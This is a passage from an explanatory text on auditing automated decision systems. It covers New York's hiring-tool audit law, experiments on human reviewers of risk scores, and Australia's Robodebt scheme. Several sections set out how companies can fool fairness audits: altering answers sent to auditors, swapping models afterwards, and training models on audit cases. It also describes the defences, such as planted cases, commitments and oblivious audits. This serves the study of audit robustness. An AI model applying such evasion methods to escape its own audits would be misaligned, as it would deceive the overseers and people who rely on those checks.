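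### New York's audit duty

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool moves 60% of men and 45% of women forward, the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

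As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the four-fifths rule). A tool that rejects 10% of women and 1% of men has a ratio of 0.91, well above that threshold, although it rejects women ten times as often. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that number.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each. The study counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Some of the employers had no vacancies in the city at the time, but among the 267 that did, only 14 had posted an audit. (The sample consisted mainly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not be typical of the city.)

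### Why so few employers published anything

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Two employers can therefore use identical software, but only one may need an audit because it gives the output more weight.

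Each employer judges for itself how much weight it gives the tool, and outsiders have no way to check. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications. The employer could say the ranking was only one factor in the recruiter's choice, even though nobody read the other 980.

An employer that has posted no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be withholding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot say how many of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

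The published results also look too good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many and perhaps most tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

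Employers have a financial reason to stay silent. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case, which might cost far more. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reports omitted a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

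The city department that enforces the law relies on complaints, but applicants who don't know that a tool scored them won't complain about it. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found only one. So some violations probably go unreported, and a closer review can find them. The 17 are unconfirmed, though, and the law's vague scope would make many of them hard to prove.

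*Null Compliance* recommends that such laws cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the output. It also suggests collecting audit reports in one place, setting a minimum impact ratio, and having employers report the same figures for human selection, because applicants cannot otherwise tell whether avoiding the software would help them. These changes would lead to many more audits, but would not show whether the tool gave the auditor the same answers it gives real applicants.

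### Thirty changed answers

Suppose an auditor with black-box access submits 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The company's model would approve 600 from the first group and 450 from the second, a ratio of 0.75, which fails a four-fifths test. The company needs 480 approvals in the second group to pass, so it changes 30 of that group's refusals to approvals before sending its answers, which raises the ratio to 0.80. It has altered 1.5% of its 2,000 answers, and its real applicants get the same decisions as before.

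To do this, the company only has to recognise the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case from a Reuters investigation. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertisement library for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

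An auditor can fight back by planting cases whose real answers it already knows. If the company changes m of its n answers and the auditor has planted k cases at random among them, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

If the company changed 30 of 2,000 answers, an auditor with 20 planted cases would have only a 26% chance of catching it. The auditor would need 199 planted cases for a 95% chance.

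It could use fewer by planting them where a company has most reason to cheat. All 30 changes are among the 550 refusals in the less successful group, so 54 people from that group whom the company had really refused would be enough. This works only if the company can't recognise these people, but it may be able to if it keeps a record of everyone it has refused.

### What a company can do after the audit

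A company can also answer every question honestly with a fair model and replace the model once the auditor has left. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved that if the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, an auditor facing this kind of manipulation has no strategy for choosing cases that beats picking them at random. The auditor cannot infer from such a model's answers for some applicants how it will treat the rest, so no case is more informative than another. Simple models are easier to audit. If a model can only apply a single income cut-off, for example, a few well-chosen questions will show roughly where the cut-off is.

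Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness the company can always restore. They assume that it must keep giving the same answers in the B cases that the auditor checked, but may change any of the others. Let N be the number of people whose answers it could change to widen the gap between the groups' approval rates. These are the people it refused in the favoured group and those it approved in the other group. If s is the size of the larger group, the company can widen the gap by at least

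(N − B)/s,

or by nothing if B is at least N.

In the example with approval rates of 60% and 45%, N is 400 + 450 = 850. If those 2,000 people are all the applicants and the auditor checks 100 of them, the company can widen the gap by 750/1,000, or 75 percentage points, from 15 points to 90. This is true even if the auditor chose the 100 most useful people to check. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 850.

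An auditor usually also wants its sample to give an accurate picture of the model. This makes the problem worse, because the auditor must use some of its checks on people whose answers the company did not want to change.

These figures apply to a company with unlimited computing power and a model that can memorise anything. Verma and colleagues found much smaller effects with ordinary models. On the COMPAS data, a company limited to logistic regression could restore very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. A company using neural networks could restore more, as the theory predicts.

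### What the auditor already knows

An auditor who has some idea of the right answers can also check whether the company's answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, showed that this check gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor knows. For example, if the auditor compares the answers with a public dataset, the company can look for answers that seem both fair and accurate on that dataset, and send those.

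Private knowledge helps somewhat. The auditor can collect its own labelled cases, count how often the company's answers disagree with the labels, and treat an error rate above a threshold as suspicious. But the threshold has to allow for honest mistakes, and the company can hide its changes within that allowance. If 20% of the unaltered answers are wrong, changing 30 of 2,000 answers from refusal to approval raises the error rate to 21.5% at most. The changes could even lower the rate if the original refusals were mistakes.

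Private labels may not help at all if they show no gap between the groups. In that case, a company that manipulates its answers to make them fairer also brings them closer to the labels, so the manipulated answers look more honest than the real ones.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. A company could typically hide 10 to 20 percentage points of unfairness, enough to cover the 15-point gap in the example. Increasing the audit from 100 cases to 5,000 eliminated the hidden unfairness only in the easiest task they reported, telling whether the person in a photograph was smiling. To fool the auditor, they used ordinary techniques for making a model fairer but applied them only to the audited answers.

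### Committing to one model

A company that changes its answers for the auditor, or replaces its model later, is using more than one model and presenting them as the same one. An auditor could prevent this by keeping a copy of the model, but companies usually treat their models as trade secrets. Cryptography offers a way to tie a company to one model without revealing it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, explain the usual procedure with an insurer that uses a model to approve or refuse claims:

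1. The insurer commits to its model. It combines the model's parameters with a secret random number, computes a short code from them and publishes the code. Nobody can feasibly work out the model from the code, and the insurer cannot feasibly find a different model that fits it.
2. The insurer proves something about the model. It might convince the auditor that the model behind the code decides at least 95% of a set of test claims correctly. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
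3. The insurer proves each decision. When a customer makes a claim, the insurer sends the decision with a proof that the committed model produced it from that customer's data.

An insurer can prove something about a model that nobody else can see, because a random check can expose an error anywhere in a long calculation. Many proof systems represent the model's arithmetic as polynomials, and the auditor asks for their values at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials are equal at very few points, so if the insurer has falsified any step, its values will almost certainly fail to match. Extra random numbers disguise the values, so the auditor learns nothing about the model's parameters.

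With this procedure, the insurer can no longer alter 30 answers on their way to the auditor, because the altered answers would not match the committed model. The insurer also cannot replace the model after the audit without failing the proof for each decision, so the calculation by Verma and colleagues no longer applies.

Those proofs can be slow. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *FAIRZK* that zkLLM, running on graphics processors, takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That delay might be tolerable for an asylum claim, but hardly for a busy recruitment website.

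### FairProof, OATH and FairZK

Three systems apply these methods to fairness. FairProof, published by Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues in 2024, proves individual fairness. OATH, published the same year by Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, covers group fairness. It samples the company's decisions about real clients and has the company prove each sampled decision, so about 7,600 proofs can replace a million. FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues, calculates a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates from the model's parameters and a few summary statistics about the population, without running the model on any cases.

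| System | What it proves | Model size and proving time, according to Zhang and colleagues | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Individual fairness | 130 parameters, several minutes | Handles only tiny models |
| OATH | Group fairness on sampled decisions | 62,000 parameters, about four days (estimate) | Needs an auditor online while the company uses the model |
| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap between groups | 47 million parameters, 343 seconds | The limit is too high to be useful |

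The figures for FairProof and OATH come from a competitor, but the difference in speed is so large that FairZK would probably still be faster in a comparison less favourable to it. FairZK ran on one processor core of an ordinary laptop. Much of its speed comes from checking answers instead of calculating them. For example, one step needs the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is slow to compute inside a proof, so the company computes all the eigenvalues beforehand and the proof only confirms that they fit the matrix.

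FairZK's weakness is the limit that it proves. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues show that

gap ≤ ¼ |Σ wᵢdᵢ| + ½ Σ |wᵢ|rᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the weight the model gives to field i, dᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that field, and rᵢ is the furthest anyone is from the average of their own group. Suppose a score has one field, the number of late reports, with a weight of 1. If the groups' averages differ by 0.4 and one claimant is 8 reports away from the average, the limit is 0.1 + 4 = 4.1. But a gap between two approval rates cannot exceed 1, so the proof rules nothing out. Nearly all of the 4.1 comes from the last term, which treats everyone as if they were as unusual as the most unusual person. In a neural network, this overestimate builds up from layer to layer.

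The same thing happened with all 18 models for which Zhang and colleagues report a limit. The lowest limit was 1.17 and the highest was above 2,000. One network trained on census data had a true gap of 0.138 and a limit of 98.37. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose and propose using them as scores to compare models of the same design. The scores are only a rough guide even for that purpose. Two of the census networks scored 56.99 and 54.79, although their true gaps were 0.095 and 0.007. An applicant who received such a proof would know that the company had done the calculation correctly, but would learn almost nothing about whether the model was fair.

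### Hiding the questions

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed oblivious audits, which use fewer resources. The company sees a large set of possible questions but never learns which answers the auditor reads.

The company and the auditor first agree on a set of candidate cases. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a short code that commits it to its answers. The auditor then chooses a random sample and fetches those answers using private information retrieval. To read the answer in position 7, the auditor sends an encrypted list that has a 1 in position 7 and a 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies its table of answers by this list, which it cannot read, and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. A lookup in a one-gibibyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

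A company that wants to hide unfairness now has to change answers throughout the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers it would have to change to hide half of a model's fairness gap. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, with race as the protected trait, the number was 39 in an ordinary audit and 156 in an oblivious one. If the auditor had planted 20 cases with known answers, its chance of noticing would be 37% in the ordinary audit and 60% in the oblivious one. In most of their other tests, the oblivious audit also required about four times as many changes and roughly doubled the chance of detection.

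The improvement is smaller than a factor of four suggests. The candidate set was twice as large as the audited sample, so the share of changed answers only doubled, from 2.8% to 5.6%. It doubled because the company wanted to be fairly sure of passing whichever sample the auditor drew. A company willing to fail the audit about half the time would need to change only about 78 answers, the same share as in an ordinary audit, so the planted cases would be no more likely to expose it.

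The method is weak when one group is small, because a few changed answers then shift that group's rate a lot. In a test on social media posts, the smaller group made up 8% of the cases and the gap was under one percentage point. Even with 50 planted cases, the auditor had less than a 3% chance of noticing the changed answers. The company also knows the whole candidate set, so it could treat all of those cases fairly and its real applicants differently. Only a link between the audited answers and the model in use, such as a proof with every decision, would prevent that.

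### Certified models that failed

A commitment prevents the company from changing its model after the audit, but the company can still design the model around the audit beforehand. Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 how badly an audit can fail when the company sees the audit cases before it commits.

Suppose the insurer saves money by refusing claims. It puts the audit cases into its training data with the correct answers. It also adds near-copies of each case that differ very slightly in one detail, and labels all of these copies "refuse". It then trains a decision tree, which sorts claims through a series of yes-or-no questions, in the ordinary way. The tree answers every audit case correctly and refuses practically everyone else. Because the insurer really did train the tree on these data, it could even prove to the auditor that it did the training correctly.

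In experiments with a version of this attack, a model could pass an audit with more than 99% accuracy and score less than 30% on new cases from the same population. Another version produced models with almost no gap between men and women in the audit and a gap of nearly 100 percentage points in use. Standard statistical tests did not reliably detect the forged training data, because the company can add copies of the audit cases until the averages match. Most of the experiments used decision trees, though early tests suggest the attack also works on neural networks.

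Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Many of the schemes allow public audit data or do not specify when the company first sees the data. FairProof and OATH, which keep checking while the company uses the model, withstood the attack. The researchers did not assess FairZK. They stress that the cryptography in the exposed schemes was sound. Each proof correctly showed how the model performed on the audit cases, but not that it would perform the same way on anyone else.

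The proposed fix changes the order of the audit. The company first commits to its model. The auditor then draws fresh cases at random, and the company proves how the committed model performs on them. Because the company can no longer prepare for the audit cases, the auditor can generalize from the results to other people using the ordinary statistics of random samples.

For example, suppose an auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, tests each model on 10,000 fresh cases, and passes those that get no more than 7% wrong. The chance of passing a model with a true error rate above 9% is less than 1 in 1,000, as is the chance of failing a model that meets the 5% limit. The auditor would need 40,000 cases to lower the passing threshold to 6% and rule out models with true error rates above 7% with the same confidence.

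The repair makes audits more expensive because the company normally sees the cases during the proof, so the auditor cannot reuse them. For a benefits agency, every round would require investigating thousands of new claims to find out what each person should have received. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives, further cryptography that would keep the cases hidden or continuous checks on real decisions. Like any guarantee based on a sample, this one holds only while future cases resemble the checked ones.

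### What a perfect proof leaves open

Like the proofs about benefit rules, even a perfect cryptographic proof does not check whether the facts in the file are correct. If a clerk enters the wrong diagnosis, the insurer can validly prove that the certified model refused the claim, but the refusal will still be wrongful. The answers that the auditor treats as correct can also be wrong, for example if they come from the insurer's own past decisions.

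The property may also not be worth proving. A hiring tool that picked names at random would have impact ratios close to 1, and a company could prove this. The tool would pass the audit that New York requires, but it would be useless to employers and unfair to the best candidates. Proving that a model is accurate would not help either if it predicts the wrong thing, like the health-care model that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

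A commitment also covers only the model, not the recruiter who reads the top 20 applications or the manager who moves the cut-off when there are too many candidates. A company could commit to the cut-off as well, but not to the recruiter's judgement.

Finally, these proofs are designed to reveal nothing about the model beyond the statement they prove. Someone whose claim the insurer refused could confirm that the certified model had made the decision, but would not learn which facts counted against them. To correct a wrong diagnosis in the file, they would need the insurer to tell them separately that it was there and that it mattered.

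## Experiments on human reviewers

Agencies and companies often respond to doubts about a model by having a person check its output before it takes effect. Researchers can measure how well this safeguard works.

Reviewers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes its two common forms. In omission errors, people do not notice that the system has made a mistake, and in commission errors, they follow it without considering evidence against it. Reviewers can also fail by overruling the system when it is right, so measuring review requires both the share of wrong outputs they reverse and the share of right ones.

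### The arithmetic of review

The fraud model in the earlier example flagged 6,500 claimants, 4,900 of them wrongly. Suppose officers review every flag and reverse 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. That spares 1,470 people a false accusation, but 3,430 false accusations remain. Officers also drop 160 correct flags, so the share of accusations that are correct rises only from about 25% to 30%.

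In general, if reviewers reverse a share a of wrong flags and a share b of right ones, then

right flags / wrong flags after review = right flags / wrong flags before review × (1 − b)/(1 − a).

Review that reverses both kinds equally often leaves this ratio unchanged, however many flags it overturns.

| Wrong flags reversed | Right flags reversed | Wrong accusations left | Share of accusations that are right |
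|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4,900 | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 3,675 | 25% |
| 30% | 10% | 3,430 | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 490 | 75% |

The officers in the second and third rows both overturn about a quarter of all flags. An agency that reports only how often its staff disagree with the model therefore cannot show whether they are correcting it or reversing flags at random. Officers who reverse 10% of correct flags would have to catch about 97% of the wrong ones for nine in ten accusations to be right.

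At three minutes a case, the 6,500 reviews would take 325 hours, or about nine weeks of one officer's time. At half an hour a case, they would occupy two officers for a year. Neither pace would help the agency find the 400 overpaid claimants whom the model missed.

### Laypeople with a risk score

Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real US defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a model's estimate. An estimate p scored 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again and 0 otherwise, so a perfect estimate scored 1.

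| | Average score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People scored higher with the model's estimate than without it, but they would have scored higher still by copying it. The scores also show that the task was hard. About 30% of the released defendants in the full data missed court or were arrested, so always answering "30%" would have scored roughly 0.79, about as well as people did with the model's help.

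Participants were also bad at judging when to trust the model. Those who were more confident in their own estimates did worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw.

Participants also used the model's advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When the model's estimate was higher than the average estimate of people who had not seen it, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. The absolute difference was small, with average increases of 7.7 and 6.4 percentage points respectively. It seems partly due to participants reacting strongly to previous convictions, which the model had already included in its estimate.

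Seeing a risk score can also change how people weigh risk when they make decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this with 2,140 laypeople, who considered either pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. Some participants estimated risks and others made decisions, and some in each group saw a model's estimate. The researchers could then compare decisions made with and without the model's estimate about people who seemed equally risky.

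In the loans task, participants who saw the model's estimates refused more applicants at every level of perceived risk. In the detention task, their decisions were more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. Green and Chen then simulated decisions in which the model improved people's estimates without changing how much weight they gave to risk. Compared with that simulation, the extra weight reduced lending by 8.3% and increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

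A test of accuracy would not detect these effects, because an officer could estimate risk better than before and still become harsher than the legislature intended. But the participants were not officials, and nobody went to jail or lost a loan because of their answers. Green and Chen argue that laypeople and professionals often show the same biases, and treat such experiments as an early warning to follow up with experts.

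### Professionals with biased advice

In an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a system programmed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, doing so 55% of the time.

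The Commission's accounts describe this result differently. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice, whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair systems alike. Both descriptions are compatible with the 55% figure. If each decision was a choice between two people, someone who never looked at the advice would still have matched it about half the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that professionals defer to machines, but better evidence that they do not filter out discrimination, since filtering it out would require them to reject the discriminatory system's advice more often than the fair system's.

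Changing the system helped more. Professionals who used the fair system made decisions with less gender bias, although their own biases still affected those decisions. According to the European Commission, participants in interviews put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Other experiments have found more deference. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants in a University of Washington study mirrored the bias of simulated AI recommendations when choosing three of five candidates to interview. They chose first without advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova is more worrying for anyone relying on review, because the people monitoring a system were less likely to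 step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Judges in two randomised trials

The first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied the Public Safety Assessment, which gives judges a set of scores based on a defendant's age and criminal history, and a recommendation about bail. Court staff gave the assessment to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, so the assignment was close to random.

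The early data cover 1,891 people. Without the score, the judge released 705 of 943 people on a signed promise to return, with no bail to pay; with it, the judge released 705 of 948 on the same terms. There were hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but the overall effect was close to zero.

The score might help a judge choose better whom to release, even if the number released stays the same. This is hard to check because the outcomes of people who had to post bail are missing, but randomisation helps. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit a new crime if released, so if the judge releases fewer of them in one group, more of them must have been required to post bail. In the early data, 22.4% of the group without the score were released and then arrested for a new offence, compared with 21.3%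 of the group with it. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used this reasoning to compare the judge's errors with and without the score. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it. So the score had some influence, but it did not make the decisions more accurate. Always following the recommendation would have been worse, mainly because it would have made more people post bail who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

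In Green and Chen's laboratory experiment, by contrast, the model did better than the people using it. The judge in Dane County had more information than their participants did, including a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes a defence lawyer's description of the defendant's job and family. The experiment also measured estimates of risk, whereas the Dane County study measured decisions about bail.

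In a second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, judges lacked most of that extra information because they made the first decision from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. Judges released about 18% of people without bail when they did not have the score and about 24% when they did. Roughly 16% of the first group and 17% of the second were arrested again within two years, a difference that chance could explain.

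The score therefore had more effect where judges knew less about the defendant. That fits the idea that independent information protects against undue influence, but the two places also differed in that Utah's judges were much harsher than the score recommended, so it had more room to make them lenient. Whether the change was an improvement depends partly on values, because someone who strongly objects to unnecessary bail will rate the same decisions differently from someone who mainly wants to prevent crime. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what people will do if released, not whether bail would prevent it.

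### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which score a reviewer sees when two equally good models disagree about an applicant. They built two such models for a selective US university, one trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applications. For each application, the admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

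Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the arbitrary differences between the models did not carry over into officers' decisions. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point.

Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point would mean that a lucky draw improved someone's chances by about a quarter. The experiment cannot exclude an effect of that size. Even if the draw had no effect, the officers may have either paid little attention to the score or used it while discounting small differences.

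The officers were experienced, and they read essays and recommendation letters as well as the score. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. Any of these factors might explain the result, but Lee and colleagues did not vary them. The experiment also could not test whether officers catch errors, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

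### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline, where workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. Chouldechova (2022) used a technical fault that had made the tool show some incorrect scores. After the tool was introduced, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments. But as Lee and colleagues recount, workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

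This happened in real work, and the workers did not know that researchers would later compare the scores they saw with the correct ones, so it is more relevant to a benefits office than a laboratory task is. However, the fault did not affect cases at random, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. Although workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, they may still have missed many errors.

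Lee and colleagues cite further evidence in favour of human review. Workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, took forward the cases of black and white children at rates that differed by 9%, whereas the gap would have been 20% if the algorithm alone had decided. But human discretion can also worsen racial disparities. In Kentucky, judges overrode recommendations of lenient bail more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones.

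Several conditions might explain why review worked better in some places than in others:

- **Independent information.** Call workers can draw on the report itself, which may contradict the score. In Green and Chen's first experiment, participants had little besides the facts that the model had already used. An officer who sees only a fraud score and the record behind it is in much the same position.
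- **Time.** Half of Green and Chen's participants finished the tutorial, the surveys and all 25 estimates within 12 minutes, which is less than half a minute per defendant. Three minutes per fraud flag is longer, but not long enough to telephone an employer.
- **Authority.** The call workers had a way to override the score and used it despite the extra step. The hiring and lending professionals could reject advice too, but had little guidance on when to do so.
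- **Feedback.** Judges see only the outcomes of the decisions they made, and an officer who upholds a wrong fraud flag may never find out unless the claimant appeals.

No experiment described here varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is still a guess.

### Green's critique

According to Lee and colleagues, Ben Green, who ran the two laboratory experiments with Yiling Chen, argues more broadly that governments have repeatedly used requirements for human oversight to legitimise algorithms without fixing the underlying problems.

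The fraud flag shows how this could happen. Critics object that three quarters of the model's flags are wrong. The agency truthfully replies that an officer reviews every flag, and the system goes ahead. But 3,430 wrong accusations remain, and the agency has less reason to improve or abandon the model. The officer may also take the blame. A rule that requires a reviewer but no evidence about the review can therefore make a poor system easier to adopt.

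*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), a study of US pretrial hearings, suggests that using a risk score may also lend legitimacy to the officials who make the decisions. If so, pairing a judge with a score makes the score look accountable and the judge look objective without making either more accurate.

Green's argument undermines the assumption that a reviewer's presence is evidence of safety, but it does not imply that agencies should remove their reviewers. Even the weak review in the example spares 1,470 people, and in Dane County the judge did better than the score alone would have done. The same problem with relying on a reviewer's presence arises in law, when deciding what counts as meaningful human review.

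### Designing the review

One reply to Green is that oversight often fails because nobody has designed it properly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. Reviewers need knowledge, authority, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well.

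In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of mistakes the system tended to make. They also wanted a clear description of their role and a chance to discuss cases with colleagues. These suggestions are sensible, but Faas and colleagues did not measure whether any of them helps people catch more errors.

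Software can direct reviewers' attention in a similar way. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. In selective abstention, the software hides uncertain predictions, so the reviewer decides those cases unaided. In selective friction, the software shows every prediction and adds a yellow warning to uncertain ones.

Abstention removes the risk that a reviewer will copy a doubtful answer. But models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data, so members of those groups would more often face a slower process that depends on the individual officer. Sargeant and colleagues therefore think friction is easier to defend under British discrimination law, though they do not claim that it leads to better decisions. A warning about uncertainty would not help when the model is confident but wrong, and reviewers might assume that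 a case without a warning is safe.

Giving reviewers more explanation is not a dependable remedy either. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which people accepted a model's output more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was correct.

### Testing the review

An agency can test whichever design it chooses before relying on it. Green and Chen propose starting with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit and can expose obvious problems before a system affects anyone, and then testing experts. Such experiments cannot reproduce a backlog or a manager's targets, but they can use cases with known answers and change one condition at a time, for example by giving half of the participants ten minutes per file instead of three.

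To measure review under a real caseload, the agency could mix settled cases into officers' ordinary work, as auditors do when they plant cases with known answers. About 320 wrong flags would be enough to estimate a 30% reversal rate to within five percentage points, and about 140 right flags would do the same for a 10% rate. At three minutes each, these would add 23 hours to the 325. The planted files would have to look like live ones, since officers who recognise a test will probably take more care. The cases would need to have been settled by full investigation, because earlier reviews might have missed the same errors.

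A randomised trial like the one in Dane County tests whether showing officers the model's output improves their decisions at all. A benefits agency could run one more easily than a court, because it can check who was really overpaid. The agency would need to keep measuring afterwards, though. Lee and colleagues note that judges in Virginia who received risk scores for sentencing used them less as time went on.

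## Inquiries into systems that acted without review

Some organisations let software act before anyone reviews the case, or rely on a review that can correct very little. Royal commissions, auditors, courts and regulators have reconstructed what happened in five such systems. These bodies could question officials, read internal advice and hear from the people affected.

### Robodebt

Australia calculates many benefits each fortnight from what the person earned in that fortnight. Under Robodebt, which the government piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, software compared the earnings people had reported with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or similar evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. This method is reliable only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight.

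An invented benefit pays 600 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above 200. Someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They correctly receive 13 × 600 = 7,800. Their tax record shows 26,000 for the year, which the software averages to 1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be 600 − (1,000 − 200)/2 = 200, so the software calculates an overpayment of 400 for each fortnight of the claim and raises a false debt of 13 × 400 = 5,200.

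A person who claimed while working and hid their earnings could have exactly the same annual income and the same total in benefits:

| | Earnings per fortnight while claiming | Benefit received | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed after losing the job | 0 | 7,800 | 0 | 5,200 |
| Claimed while working | 2,000 | 7,800 | 7,800 | 5,200 |

Averaging gets both debts wrong. A cleverer formula would not help, because nothing in the annual figure distinguishes the two people.

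Before Robodebt, officials usually examined such discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme passed this work to benefit recipients, who sometimes had to find payslips from several years earlier. Once officials no longer did this work, the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The government had early warnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. An appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling, but the government did not appeal and continued the scheme. It did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case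 in the Federal Court.

When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that sum. Some of those people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not prove it. The remedy was refunds, cancellation of the remaining debts and A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

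### MiDAS

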